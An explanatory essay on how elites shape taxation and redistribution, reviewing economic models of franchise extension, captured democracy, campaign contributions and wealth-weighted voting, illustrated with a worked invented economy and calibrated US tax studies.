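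A secure elite can build a more effective state than an insecure one, even if it intends to keep the revenue for itself. Easaw and Leppälä (2023), in *Democracy, State Capacity and Public Finance*, extend this argument to elections. In their model, closer competition between parties leads to more public goods and leaves less money for the party in office. Because the governing party has less to gain from future revenue, it invests less in the ability to collect it, which eventually reduces public goods. They cite work by Besley and Marta Reynal-Querol which found that hereditary rulers, who can pass the state on to their heirs, were better at building capacity. They also cite historical studies in which centralised governments with limits on the ruler's power had greater fiscal capacity than absolutist ones, so the evidence doesn't show that unchecked rule is better for building capacity.

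Muñoz-Sobrado adds citizens' choice of how honestly to report their income. Cheating is possible but costly. A purely selfish citizen ignores how the government spends the revenue, since one person's tax makes no difference to public services. Muñoz-Sobrado's citizens give some weight to what would happen if everyone reported the same amount as they do, so they report more when the government spends the revenue on something they value.

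A selfish elite then has a reason to provide public goods, because they raise tax revenue. If σ is 0.25 and citizens give equal weight to their own interest and to this moral test, the elite pays for public goods once a dollar of them is worth about 62 cents, rather than 80 cents. The elite still sets the tax rate that maximizes revenue.

The elite may also know better than citizens how valuable public spending would be. By choosing public goods, it can convince citizens that the spending is worthwhile, and they pay more tax in the same period. Muñoz-Sobrado calls this a "credible reform" and gives the Nordic countries and Botswana after the discovery of diamonds as examples. Botswana is an awkward example, because a government can collect diamond revenue without relying much on the honesty of ordinary taxpayers.

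### Giving up power to avoid a revolt

Most Western countries widened the franchise in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, even though an elite that controls the law has reason to refuse the poor the vote if they gain from voting. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains this by the threat of revolution and the elite's inability to make credible promises about the future.

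In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor majority can overthrow the elite and seize its wealth, but this destroys part of the economy. A revolt is possible only in some periods, and in those periods the elite can respond with transfers or by giving the poor the vote. Once the danger passes, an elite that is still in power can cut the tax back to zero. The poor know this, so they may revolt even if the elite offers them the largest transfer it can pay today. If they get the vote, which by assumption the elite can't take away again, the median voter sets the tax in every later period, whether or not a revolt is possible.

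In an example economy, 90 people earn 26 each and ten rich people earn 266 each, which keeps the mean at 50. Taxes do no damage up to a rate of 40%, and nobody will pay more than that. A revolt always succeeds but destroys 40% of the economy, and people value each period's income at 90% of the previous period's.

| Outcome | Income of each of the 90, per period |
|---|---|
| No transfers | 26 |
| Democracy, with a 40% tax | 36 |
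| After a revolt | 33 |

Democracy is therefore enough to prevent a revolt. It leaves each rich person with 180 instead of 266, but a revolt would leave them with nothing. The rich would still prefer to avoid democracy and pay a 40% tax only in the periods when a revolt is possible.

Whether the majority accepts transfers instead of the vote depends on how often it can threaten revolt. If a revolt is possible in one period out of ten, an offer of transfers in only those periods is worth an average of 28 per period to each of the 90 people in the majority, and they would revolt unless the elite extended the vote. If a revolt is possible in nine periods out of ten, the same offer is worth 35, and the elite can stay in power. Better organised poor people can threaten revolt more often, so in this model they are less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany,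 whose socialist party was the most developed at the time, built a welfare state.

In the original proposition, the elite extends the vote whenever the threat of revolt arises in fewer than 74% of periods in this example. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) published a correction under the same title. The original result does not hold at frequencies between about 22% and 74%. If the poor expect to get the vote the next time a revolt is possible, they will accept transfers now and wait, so the elite gains by delaying. But if the elite always delays, the poor will revolt. Neither policy is stable, so the elite must leave some doubt about whether it will extend the vote. Below 22%, it still extends the vote at once.

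The argument relies on strong assumptions. Revolts always succeed, and everyone joins because participants can exclude those who stay home from the proceeds. Granting the vote must also bind the elite more than a promise would, which it doesn't if the elite can stage a coup or control the elected government.

### Widening the vote to end political favours

In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (Lizzeri and Persico, 2004), the elite can extend the vote without being threatened. When few people can vote, a party can win by handing out favours, and many members of the elite may get nothing.

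In one example, 100 people have one unit of money each, and only 50 of them, the elite, can vote. A public good, such as clean water, would use up all 100 units and be worth 3 to each person. If one party promises the public good, its rival can tax away everyone's money and offer slightly more than 3 units to each of 33 voters. The rival wins by 33 votes to 17, and everyone else, including the other 17 members of the elite, ends up with nothing.

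If all 100 people can vote, the 33 favoured members of the elite are no longer a majority. Parties can't win by offering favours, so both promise the public good and everyone gets 3. The 17 neglected members of the elite gain 3 each, and the favoured 33 lose almost nothing. No member of the elite would oppose extending the vote, and any member unsure of being among the favoured 33 would support it.

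This result depends on the public good. Lizzeri and Persico prove that if politics consists only of handing out money, the whole elite opposes a wider vote, because the newcomers will claim a share. In the example, the public good has to be worth more than 2, or parties could buy a majority of all 100 voters with favours. In their fuller model, voters also have party loyalties and the government can vary the amount of the public good. Elite members who were getting the most favours then lose from reform, but a majority of the elite supports it if public goods are valuable enough.

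A split within the elite can also end oligarchy in Acemoglu's model of entry barriers. Owners who are no longer good at running firms may be better off as workers in a democracy, with a decent wage and a transfer, than as owners in an oligarchy. They don't give up their firms individually, because each would then become a worker under the same oligarchy. But under some conditions, once they are a majority of the elite, they can vote to end the oligarchy.

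The two theories predict different changes in the budget after the elite extends the franchise. If the elite is giving way to a threat, taxes and transfers to the poor should rise. If it wants to end political favours, spending should shift towards public goods, and total taxes need not rise. Both theories were developed with nineteenth-century Britain in mind, where spending on sewers and clean water rose but historians disagree about the threat of revolution. Lizzeri and Persico regard their explanation as complementary to the threat of revolt, so evidence of unrest before a reform would not refute it.

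## How an elite can control policy in a democracy

Both theories of franchise reform in the last section assume that once more people can vote, votes determine policy. But a rich minority may still get the policy it wants by spending money on lobbying, political parties or intimidation. Whether it does so depends on how much it would otherwise lose.

### The price of control

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of captured democracy, the elite can pay a cost Γ to control every party's agenda after the vote is extended to more people. If Γ is less than what the elite would lose under the median voter's preferred tax, the elite pays, and extending the vote changes neither taxes nor the distribution of income. Before the reform, the elite had no reason to pay because the law already gave it control.

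In the invented economy, the median voter's 40% tax would cut each rich person's income from 265 to 175. The ten of them would lose 900 in total, so if controlling policy costs less than 900, they pay for it and keep the tax at zero. If control costs 500, for instance, each rich person pays 50 and keeps 215.

The other 90 people have less at stake. The tax is worth 8 to each poor person and 4 to each middle-group person, or 500 altogether. The rich would lose 400 more than that because of the cost of taxation, which nobody receives. So even if the 90 pooled their money to keep the rich out of politics, the rich could outbid them.

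In the variant where the elite directs spending but can't keep taxes low, taxes rise when the country becomes a democracy, though inequality may hardly change.

| Outcome | Tax | Poor | Middle | Rich | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich keep the tax at zero | 0% | 20 | 30 | 265 | 0.47 |
| Median voter decides, equal transfer | 40% | 28 | 34 | 175 | 0.31 |
| Rich take half the revenue, rest shared equally | 40% | 20 | 26 | 247 | 0.46 |
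| Rich take all the revenue | 40% | 12 | 18 | 319 | 0.62 |

If the rich take half the revenue, the government collects as much as it would under the median voter, but the Gini coefficient is almost the same as with no tax. Anyone who measured redistribution by tax revenue would wrongly conclude that democracy had a large effect on it.

Control of the budget can be worth more to the rich than control of the tax rate. If they receive all the revenue from a 40% tax, each is 144 better off than under the median voter's policy, so together they would pay up to 1,440 for that control, compared with 900 for a zero tax. Being able to set the tax rate as well would add only about 1 to each rich person's gain.

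But voters seem to have little reason to accept a 40% tax on these terms. If everyone shares only a fraction s of the revenue equally and the rich take the rest, the middle group's preferred tax rate is 1 − 0.6/s. When the rich take a fifth of the revenue, the middle group wants a 25% tax, and when they take two-fifths or more, it wants no tax at all. The variant therefore works only if voters don't see where the money goes or can't easily cut the tax.

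### Why an elite may spend more in a democracy

The proposition assumes that the elite acts as a single buyer facing a fixed price. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson instead let each person choose how much to contribute to their group's de facto power. The policy in their model is a labour-market rule that holds down wages, but they note that the citizens' preferred policy could equally be redistribution.

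In each period, the elite's power is its total spending multiplied by a measure of how effective that spending is. The citizens' power has three parts: their own spending; how well they organise, which varies from period to period; and, in a democracy, a fixed advantage, η, from their numbers. The more powerful group sets policy for that period and chooses whether the country will be a democracy in the next.

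We can put numbers on this with the invented economy. Suppose that people look only at the current period and that the chance of the rich controlling policy is

1 − e^(−x/30), where x = S + 20 − η.

Here S is the total amount the rich spend, and η is 15 in a democracy and zero otherwise. If the rich spent nothing, they would have a 49% chance of control without democracy and a 15% chance with it.

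Control is worth 90 to each rich person, so each keeps contributing until one more unit of spending raises the chance of control by only 1/90. This happens when x is 33 and the chance of control is 67%, whatever the value of η. The rich spend 13 without democracy and 28 with it, and the extra 15 cancels the citizens' advantage. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance.

The citizens contribute nothing because a poor person gains only 8 from defeating the rich. Another unit of spending changes the probability of that by at most 1/30, so it is worth at most 0.27 to that person, which is less than the unit spent.

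Policy is then equally likely to favour the rich with or without democracy, but the rich waste more money on politics in a democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this waste may help explain why many democracies have had disappointing economic results.

If the rich also care about later periods, a larger democratic advantage makes them more likely to control policy. If they lost control, they would have to pay more for it in every later democratic period, so they try harder to avoid losing.

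In an extension of the model, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that overthrowing a democracy takes more power than influencing its policies. Each extra unit the elite spends in a democracy then raises both its chance of getting its preferred policy now and its chance of ending the democracy. Under certain assumptions about how citizens' strength varies, the elite gets its preferred policy more often in a democracy than in a dictatorship. Citizens still choose democracy when they can, provided they value the public goods it supplies regardless of who controls other policies.

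### What limits elite control

Members of the elite have a free-rider problem too. In the example, each of the ten rich people considers only their own gain of 90. If they acted together, they would count the full gain of 900, spend 97 in a democracy and control policy 97% of the time. If the 900 were instead split among 20 people acting separately, each would gain 45 and the chance of control in a democracy would be 33%. A small, cohesive elite is therefore more likely to control policy than a large one with the same total wealth.

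Invariance also requires money to be as effective in a democracy as it was before. Laws against bribery, vote buying and private violence can make it less effective. If they halve the power gained from each unit of spending, the rich's chance of control in the example falls from 67% to 33%, and they spend 14 instead of 28.

A very large democratic advantage can also stop the spending. If η is 50, two outcomes are possible. All ten rich people may contribute about 6 each and keep their 67% chance of control. Or none may contribute, because a person acting alone would have to spend 63 for a two-thirds chance of gaining 90, an expected gain of only 60. Whether democracy is secure can then depend on what members of the elite expect each other to do.

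The exact cancellation also depends on the model's mathematical assumptions. If each further unit of political spending is harder to find than the last, the elite offsets only part of the citizens' advantage. This seems more realistic, so a sensible reading of the model is that a wider vote may have some effect, but much less than the change in the law suggests.

An elite spends less on politics when reforms reduce what it stands to gain. Acemoglu and Robinson contrast England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and also abolished trading monopolies, with the American South after the Civil War, where former slaves got the vote but landowners kept their plantations.

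### Campaign money

In the models above, money buys power directly. Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Electoral Competition and Special Interest Politics*, explain how it can buy power through an ordinary election campaign. Informed voters consider both the parties' proposals and ideology, while campaign spending can sway uninformed voters. A lobby offers each party money that depends on the party's platform. The offer needn't be explicit, since politicians who favour gun control already know not to expect donations from the National Rifle Association.

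A party that moves towards the lobby loses informed votes and gains money with which to win uninformed ones. The lobby pays just enough to make up for the lost votes. Each party then behaves as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of the lobby's welfare and that of the average informed voter. The lobby's relative weight is proportional to

αh / ((1 − α)f),

where α is the share of voters who are uninformed, h measures how many votes campaign money wins, and f measures how readily informed voters switch parties over policy.

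Suppose that people's satisfaction is the logarithm of their after-tax income, that everyone shares the revenue equally, and that only the rich have a lobby. In the invented economy, the parties would offer a tax of 39% without the lobby. The tax falls to 32% if the lobby makes each rich person count as much as two other people, to 17% if each counts as much as five, and to zero only if each counts as much as eleven. So campaign money may lower the tax a good deal without giving the rich everything they want.

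Even without a lobby, the median voter is not decisive in this model. Parties can't tell exactly how each person will vote, and someone with a lot to lose is more likely to switch than someone with a little to gain. If satisfaction were proportional to income, the parties would offer no tax even without lobbying, because a tax lowers mean income. A low tax can therefore result from the strength of the rich minority's preferences as well as from its spending on lobbying.

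When the lobby pays each party only enough to replace the informed votes it loses by moving towards the lobby's position, the money has no effect on how many seats either party wins. A study of whether money wins elections could therefore find no effect even if the money had a large effect on policy. The party more likely to win gets more money and moves further towards the lobby's position.

The rich gain from campaign money because they have a lobby and the poor usually don't. If every voter belonged to exactly one lobby and the informed voters were typical of the electorate, the lobbies' effects would cancel out and parties would choose the same policies as with no lobbying.

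More inequality may also increase the amount of money in politics. In Campante (2011), *Redistribution in a Model of Voting and Campaign Contributions*, richer people give more and parties move towards their donors, although no single contribution makes a noticeable difference. As inequality rises, the median voter wants more redistribution, but the rich become a more important source of funds, so redistribution first rises with inequality and then falls. In data from US presidential elections, Campante found that inequality increased contributions to Republicans but not to Democrats, as the model predicts.

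The US Tax Reform Act of 1986 mostly benefited wealthy taxpayers. Larcinese and Parmigiani, in *Income Inequality and Campaign Contributions*, found that it caused a spike in individual contributions, predominantly from people at the top of the income distribution. This supports the link from inequality to donations, but it doesn't show whether the donations affected policy.

*Concentration of Campaign Contributions and the Impact of Wealth* finds that the share of US political contributions that came from the wealthy rose almost fivefold, and that politicians who received more from them were more likely to vote in line with their interests. The paper argues that this effect is causal, though it is difficult to isolate because rich donors also favour politicians who already agree with them. Bouton, Castanheira and Drazen find that several conclusions about large donors may change once a model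 includes small ones.

### Local and national governments

Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee used a model of this kind in 2000 to ask whether local governments are easier to capture than national ones. They found that the answer depends on how well informed voters are at each level, how well organised the elite is, and how competitive the elections are.

Under Grossman and Helpman's formula, if half the voters in a village are uninformed about local policy but only a fifth of voters are uninformed about national policy, the lobby's weight is four times as large in the village, other things being equal. Elites may also find it easier to organise where a few families know each other. But some villages have equal landholdings and attentive voters, so capture should vary more between local governments than a national average would show.

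The predicted effect of elite capture is mainly on spending. If the national government raises the money and a village council distributes it, a captured council can send the benefits to richer residents while the tax rate stays the same.

### Unequal participation

Elites can have more influence than their numbers warrant even if nobody tries to buy policy. *Unequal Societies* (Bénabou 2000) used US data for 1952 to 1988 to work out who would be decisive if only one kind of political activity counted, such as voting or contributing to campaigns. The poorest 16% of Americans made up about 12% of voters and 4% of campaign contributors, while the richest 5% made up about 6% of voters and 16% of contributors.

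The decisive person would be at about the 56th percentile of income if only votes counted, and at the 74th if only the number of contributions counted. Mean income in the United States was at about the 63rd percentile, so in the tax model the person at the 56th would want some redistribution and the person at the 74th would want none. Bénabou's data don't include the size of contributions, so they understate the influence of the rich. In the invented economy, even the person at the 74th percentile is in the middle group, so the tax would stay at 40%.

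A bias towards the rich lowers the tax, but by itself it doesn't explain why more unequal countries often redistribute less. Bénabou adds that some redistribution makes the economy more productive, for example because poor families can't borrow enough for education and nobody can fully insure against bad luck.

Suppose incomes are log-normal and people choose between keeping their own incomes and sharing all income equally. The table gives the share of people who would gain from sharing.

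| Gini before sharing | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing leaves total income unchanged | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| Sharing raises total income by 16% | 77% | 71% | 77% |

If sharing doesn't increase total income, support for it always rises with inequality. If sharing does increase total income, almost everybody gains from it in an equal society. As inequality grows, support falls because more people are rich enough to lose from sharing despite the extra income. Support rises again only when there are very many poor people.

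If the median voter decides, sharing passes in every case in the table. If the person at the 74th percentile decides, the productive version passes at a Gini of 0.14, fails at 0.30 and passes again at 0.60. This pattern requires both the political bias and the gain in productivity. Bénabou made the same point in a later lecture, *Inequality and Redistribution* (2022), arguing that political bias alone explains why the poor don't expropriate the rich but doesn't change the link between inequality and redistribution.

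Low redistribution also keeps inequality high, because poor families invest less in their children. Two countries with the same preferences and political bias can therefore settle into different patterns, one equal with high redistribution and the other unequal with low redistribution. Bénabou explains the difference between Western Europe and the United States this way, without assuming that American politics is more biased towards the rich.

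### Agendas, patronage and threats

Elites can also limit what voters get to choose. The table applies several such limits to the invented economy. The paragraphs below explain the numbers assumed in each row.

| Limit on the median voter | Tax | Poor | Middle | Rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 28 | 34 | 175 |
| Rich write the proposals, existing tax is 60% | 20% | 25 | 33 | 221 |
| Rich form a coalition with officials | 4.5% | 19 | 34 or 29 | 253 |
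| Constitution caps the tax at 10% | 10% | 23 | 32 | 243 |
| Rich threaten a coup | 23% | 26 | 33 | 215 |
| Capital flight makes taxes four times as costly | 10% | 22 | 31 | 243 |

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published the standard model of agenda control in 1978. One person or body makes a proposal, and if voters reject it, policy goes back to a fixed fallback. Voters accept anything they like at least as much as the fallback. In an example where the rich make the proposal and the fallback is the existing tax, if that tax is 60%, the middle group is equally happy with 20%, so the rich can propose a rate just above 20% and win by 65 votes to 35. If the existing tax is zero, the rich can keep it there by proposing nothing, although 90 people want a higher tax.

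Agenda control can also lead to high taxes. Romer and Rosenthal studied officials who want large budgets. If rejecting the official's proposal would mean a tax of zero, such an official could get the middle group to accept a tax of almost 80%.

Patronage lets the rich use public money to win a majority. Acemoglu and colleagues summarise a 2011 model by Acemoglu, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni in which the elite keeps the state weak and forms a coalition with people who benefit from patronage. Taxes may rise to pay state employees without any increase in redistribution.

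In the invented economy, ten rich people need 41 allies for a majority. They can win them with a 4.5% tax spent entirely on extra pay for 41 middle-group officials. Each official gets just over 34, slightly more than under the 40% tax with equal transfers. The rich lose 12 each instead of 90, while the poor and the other 14 middle-group people pay the tax and get nothing. This works only if the middle group can't vote all the revenue to itself, because each member would then get about 50.

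A constitution can cap taxes or protect property, and an outgoing regime can write these limits before it gives up power. Acemoglu and colleagues mention the constitution that Chile's military government left behind. Under a tax cap, the median voter still decides how to spend the revenue, so we should expect low taxes but not spending that favours the rich.

The threat of a coup can limit taxes without a coup ever happening. Suppose a coup would return the tax to zero and cost each rich person 50. The rich would then put up with any tax that costs them less than 50 each, which means rates up to about 23%, and voters who understand this will not set a higher rate. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an argument by Matthew Ellman and Leonard Wantchekon that fear of a military coup led voters in El Salvador to support the right-wing ARENA party, which kept redistribution off the agenda.

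Under the threat of capital flight, the median voter still decides but wants a lower tax. Researchers have argued that this threat restrained governments in Sweden in 1992, in new Latin American democracies and in South Africa after apartheid. Kenworthy points out in *Capitalism, inequality, and democracy* that actual capital flight from rich democracies has been relatively minor, because firms make money from the skills, business networks and infrastructure they find there. This weakens the argument but doesn't disprove it, since capital may stay because a government cut taxes in response to the threat.

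The elite has less reason to interfere if the government gets most of its revenue from oil or minerals, because extending the vote to more people then costs the rich little in taxes.

### Telling capture from a median voter who wants low taxes

When taxes stay low after a country widens the vote, the obvious way to check for elite capture is to ask voters what tax rate they want and compare it with the actual rate. In the invented economy, the middle group wants a 40% tax rate and gets 0%, so it has lost control of policy.

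A survey can miss capture, however. Middle-group voters who expect the rich to take two-fifths of any revenue will truthfully say they want no tax, even though they would want a 40% tax if they trusted the government to share the money equally. Campaign spending may also have changed what people want. To tell these cases apart, a survey would have to ask about taxes whose proceeds verifiably go to everyone.

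Political spending is more informative than tax rates. If the median voter already wants no tax, the rich have no reason to spend money to prevent one. Under capture, their political spending should rise when more people can vote, even if taxes don't, as it does from 13 to 28 in the example. But bribes and intimidation rarely appear in public records, and a threat that works may cost nothing.

The best evidence would come from a reform that makes it harder for the elite to control policy without changing who can vote or what voters want, such as a secret ballot or a strict limit on donations. Taxes or transfers to the poor should rise after the reform if the elite was in control, and taxes and spending should stay the same if the median voter was already getting their way. In the example, laws that halve the effectiveness of the elite's money would raise the average tax over many periods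 from about 13% to 27%.

Researchers would also need to look at who receives the spending, since ending an elite's control of the budget could leave revenue unchanged.

Comparing countries before and after they become democracies is less reliable. Acemoglu and colleagues note that elites may block the democratizations that would have led to the most redistribution. The countries that do democratize would then be those where the rich had least to fear from redistribution, and taxes there might change little even if no elite captured the new government.

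## Rules that weight votes by wealth, and what they predict

Many models of taxation use a wealth-weighted rule, which lies between the median-voter and elite-capture rules. Everybody has some influence on the tax, but richer people have more. The rule stands in for the lobbying, campaign money and unequal turnout described in the last section, without modelling how any of them works.

### One dollar, one vote

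Suppose people in the invented economy have one vote for each dollar of income. The rich earn 2,650 of the total 5,000, which gives them 53% of the votes. The median vote therefore belongs to a rich person, and the tax is zero. The median voter theorem still applies, with votes counted by income instead of by person.

"One dollar, one vote" can also mean averaging the tax rates that people want, with each person counting in proportion to income. The poor earn 14% of total income and want a tax of 60%, the middle group earns 33% and wants 40%, and the rich earn 53% and want no tax. The weighted average is

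0.14 × 60% + 0.33 × 40% + 0.53 × 0% = 21.6%.

No election would produce this average, and people could manipulate it. If the poor said they wanted 100%, the average would rise to 27.2%, while the median voter's rate would stay at 40%. The average also depends on treating the rich as wanting a rate of zero. The formula 1 − y/ȳ gives them a preferred rate of −430%, which would pull the average far below zero if it were included.

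A government could also ignore who gets the money and maximise total income. Since every tax in the model destroys some income, this government would set the tax rate at zero.

| Rule | Tax | Poor | Middle | Rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 40% | 28 | 34 | 175 |
| Preferred rates averaged by income share | 21.6% | 25 | 33 | 217 |
| One dollar, one vote | 0% | 20 | 30 | 265 |
| Highest total income | 0% | 20 | 30 | 265 |

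People's incomes, their preferences and the cost of taxation are the same in every row, so the rule alone moves the tax from 0 to 40%.

Economists often want a rule less extreme than one dollar, one vote. Bénabou's formula, which several of the models below use, gives each person a number of votes proportional to their wealth raised to a power χ. If χ is 0, everyone has one vote, and if χ is 1, votes are proportional to wealth. If we apply the formula to incomes in the invented economy with χ = 0.5, a rich person has three times as many votes as a middle-group person, and the rich together have 26% of the votes. The middle group is still decisive, so the tax stays at 40%. The rich get a majority only when χ reaches about 0.95, and the tax then drops straight to zero. With a smoother distribution of incomes, the tax would fall gradually as χ rose.

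### Parties that can't predict votes

Grossman and Helpman's model of campaign money uses probabilistic voting, a rule that Assar Lindbeck and Jörgen Weibull developed in 1987. Each voter prefers one party for reasons unrelated to taxes, and the parties know only how these loyalties are distributed within each group.

A party that makes a group slightly better off wins a few more of its votes, not all of them. Suppose a group has n people, and each extra unit of satisfaction raises the chance of winning a member's vote by f. Raising each member's satisfaction by a small amount Δu then gains the party n × f × Δu votes. The party adjusts the tax until the votes it would gain from one group equal those it would lose from another. This tax maximises the sum of everyone's satisfaction, weighted by their group's f. The other party faces the same problem, so both offer the same tax.

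Groups with many swing voters have a high f, so a group's influence here depends on how easily its members change their vote. Wealth adds influence only if rich people switch more readily. With logarithmic satisfaction, parties in the invented economy without a lobby offer a 39% tax. The tax falls to 35% if the poor are half as likely to switch as everyone else, and rises to 45% if they are twice as likely.

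The rule avoids voting cycles, but nobody observes voters' party loyalties. In *The Politics of Flat Taxes*, Carroll and colleagues point out that the result depends on whether a voter's loyalty is added to their satisfaction or multiplies it. Parties maximise the sum of people's satisfaction if loyalty is added, but if it multiplies, they maximise the sum of the logarithms of their satisfaction, which gives more weight to people who are badly off.

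If satisfaction equals after-tax income, parties in the invented economy offer no tax when loyalty is added to satisfaction, as in the last section, but a 39% tax when loyalty multiplies it. No data on incomes or taxes could show which assumption is right.

### Median voters in models of the US economy

The invented economy can show that the rule matters, but not which rule best predicts real taxes. To find that out, economists calibrate a model by choosing its parameters to match known facts about a country, such as how much capital it has and how unequal incomes are. They then compare the tax the model predicts with the actual one.

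*On the Size of U.S. Government* (Ríos-Rull and Krusell, 1997) uses a version of the Meltzer–Richard model in which people save as well as work, so taxes discourage both. Everyone pays the same tax rate on all income. The revenue funds a fixed amount of government purchases and an equal transfer to everyone, and people vote repeatedly on the size of the transfer. When calibrated to the postwar United States, the model predicted transfers "quite close" to the actual ones. Carroll and colleagues put US transfers at 9.1% of GDP, which is near Ríos-Rull and Krusell's own estimate.

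The American Economic Review published the study in 1999, but its good fit turned out to depend on the model's delay between a vote and the resulting tax. Azzimonti, de Francisco and Krusell (2005), in *Median-voter Equilibria in the Neoclassical Growth Model under Aggregation*, removed this delay. The tax then falls on capital that people have already accumulated, which can't shrink in response, so the median voter loses little by taxing it. The median voter taxes away most of the differences in wealth, and the economy ends up much more equal than most developed countries. In a two-period example, a median voter who starts with no wealth has more than 45% of mean wealth by the second period.

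Azzimonti and colleagues conclude that a successful model needs taxation to cost more or to benefit the median voter less. The delay is one way to raise the cost, but they note that it is unclear how long such delays are in practice. Their model is also limited because people in it differ only in wealth, not in earning ability.

Corbae, D'Erasmo and Kuruscu (2008), in *Politico Economic Consequences of Rising Wage Inequality*, added wages that rise and fall unpredictably. People in their model can protect themselves only by saving, so voters want transfers partly as insurance. Corbae and colleagues used a survey that follows American families over time to measure how people moved between five wage levels from 1978 to 1979 and from 1995 to 1996. The median wage fell from 87% of the mean in 1979 to 79% in 1996, so a median-voter model should predict more redistribution.

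The table compares the average federal tax rate on households, after tax credits, with the rates that the model predicts under different rules.

| | 1979 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 22% | 23% |
| Median voter, voting every year | 35.6% | 37.2% |
| Median voter, voting once for a permanent tax | 33.0% | 32.8% |
| Government that maximises average welfare every year | 37.1% | 36.4% |

When the median voter chooses the tax every year, the model roughly matches the small rise in the rate, but the rate it predicts is about 14 percentage points too high in both years. A government that maximised average welfare would choose nearly the same rate, so that rule does little to close the gap. Voting once for a permanent tax lowers the rate, because the voter then counts all the future damage, but it is still too high.

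The model matches the change in the tax burden less well. The tax rate of the poorest fifth, relative to that of the middle fifth, fell by 36% in the data and by 15% in the model.

In a model like this, the decisive voter need not have the median wage or the median wealth. A person with a mid-level wage and few savings, one with a lower wage and twice the savings, and one with the lowest wage and three times the savings all prefer the same tax rate, 43.3%. To find the decisive voter, Corbae and colleagues had to calculate everyone's preferred rate and take the median.

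### Voting on several taxes

In *Majority Voting*, Carroll, Dolmas and Young (2014) model people who face the same kind of wage risk and vote once on permanent, separate tax rates on consumption, wages and income from capital. Voters choose no tax on wages and almost no transfers, which the paper describes as "inconsistent with observed tax systems". The 2019 version, *The Politics of Flat Taxes*, gives the same result when each person has one vote, but a very different one when votes depend on wealth.

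The economy starts with actual US taxes, and a fifth of output goes to government purchases that benefit nobody. The two wealth-weighted rows use Bénabou's formula.

| | Consumption tax | Tax on wages | Tax on capital income | Transfer, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual US taxes | 6.4% | 23.4% | 27.3% | 9.1 |
| One person, one vote | 16% | 0% | 19% | 0.3 |
| Probabilistic voting | 18% | 0% | 14% | 0 |
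| Wealth-weighted, χ = 0.3 | 0% | 20% | 10% | 0 |
| Wealth-weighted, χ = 0.5 | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0 |

Most voters live mainly on their wages and don't want to tax them. A consumption tax appeals to people with little wealth because it works like a one-off levy on existing wealth, which loses value when prices rise. But it also takes a larger share of a poor person's income than of a rich person's. A tax on capital income falls on the rich, but it discourages saving and eventually lowers wages, so voters settle on a mix of the two taxes.

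The transfer almost disappears because, as in Benabou and Ok's work on upward mobility, poor people expect to be closer to average in future and are voting on a permanent policy. When Carroll and colleagues fixed each person's wage for life, voters chose much larger transfers. Transfers also rose when people gave less weight to the future when voting. The tax on wages stayed at zero in both cases. The calibrated model overstates how much earnings change, so it probably understates support for transfers.

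Under wealth-weighted voting, rich people who live on their capital have enough votes to shift the tax onto wages. The median vote belongs to someone at the 69th percentile of wealth when χ is 0.3 and at the 75th when χ is 0.5. The predicted tax on wages is then close to the actual one, but the predicted transfer is still wrongly zero.

Which taxes are on the ballot matters as much as how votes are weighted. When Carroll and colleagues allowed the government to subsidise wages, the majority chose a 70% subsidy, a 110% consumption tax and a 10% tax on capital income, with a transfer worth about a fifth of initial output. The same policy won when votes were moderately weighted by wealth, at both values of χ.

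Carroll and colleagues conclude that differences in countries' endowments, markets and preferences are more promising explanations for their tax systems than the details of their politics. The result with subsidies supports this, but it is further from real tax systems than any row in the table. With the more ordinary choice of taxes, the voting rule determines whether wages are taxed at 0% or 30%.

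### Public purchases and automation

A wealth bias doesn't always lead to a smaller government. Bachmann and Bai (2010), in *Government Purchases Over the Business Cycle*, study a government that buys goods and services and pays no transfers. Richer people pay more tax for each unit of purchases, which gives them a reason to want less, but they also gain less from another unit of private consumption. If satisfaction from consumption flattens out at least as fast as a logarithm, as economists usually assume, the second effect is stronger and richer people want more public purchases.

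In one model, the government maximises a sum of people's welfare that gives wealthier people more weight. Wealth becomes more equal in booms, so poorer people, who want lower government purchases, gain influence at the same time as higher output makes everyone want more purchases. Purchases therefore rise less in booms than they would if everyone counted equally. This fits the United States, where purchases follow the business cycle less closely than consumption or investment does.

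Bachmann and Bai calibrated the model to US wealth inequality and found the wealth bias that reproduces the weak correlation observed between government purchases and output. Carroll and colleagues report this bias as χ = 0.55. The test concerns year-to-year movements, not the level of tax, which in this model just covers government purchases. Bachmann and Bai don't claim that theirs is the only explanation for the weak correlation.

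In Jacobs and Zamparelli (2025), *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, people vote on how far firms should replace workers with machines, and someone who lives on wages wants less automation than someone who lives on capital. If wealth is more concentrated than earnings, one vote per person leads to less automation than would maximise output, and one vote per dollar of wealth may lead to more. Both gaps widen as wealth becomes more concentrated. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* (Atolia, Holland and Kreamer, 2024) assumes that workers are the majority and own no capital. In the long run, workers tax capital more heavily than wages and pay themselves a basic income. While automation is spreading, however, they vote for lower taxes on capital, because faster investment raises their future wages and transfers. Compared with leaving taxes unchanged, the policy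 workers choose is worth 0.7% of consumption to them and 21.6% to the owners of capital. Workers give up transfers now for higher income later, while owners gain both now and later.

### Where the weights come from

Median-voter models tend to predict too much redistribution, and giving the rich more votes can usually improve the fit. *Income Inequality And Political Inequality In The U.S* (Brendler 2014) does this for the 1980s. The Gini coefficient of US incomes before taxes and transfers rose from 0.479 in 1979 to 0.525 in 1990, yet taxes and transfers reduced inequality by less than before. One reason was the Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981, which cut the top income tax rate from 70% to 50%.

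Brendler's model predicts that redistribution would have risen with one vote per person, but predicts a fall when votes are weighted by wealth. The weighting moves the decisive voter from the poorest fifth by income to the second-highest tenth, and into the richest tenth by wealth.

Brendler chose the degree of wealth bias to reproduce the tax cut, so the tax cut can't also be evidence for the bias. The model also predicts that transfers would do less to reduce inequality, a result Brendler did not target, but this is a weak test because lower taxes leave less money for transfers.

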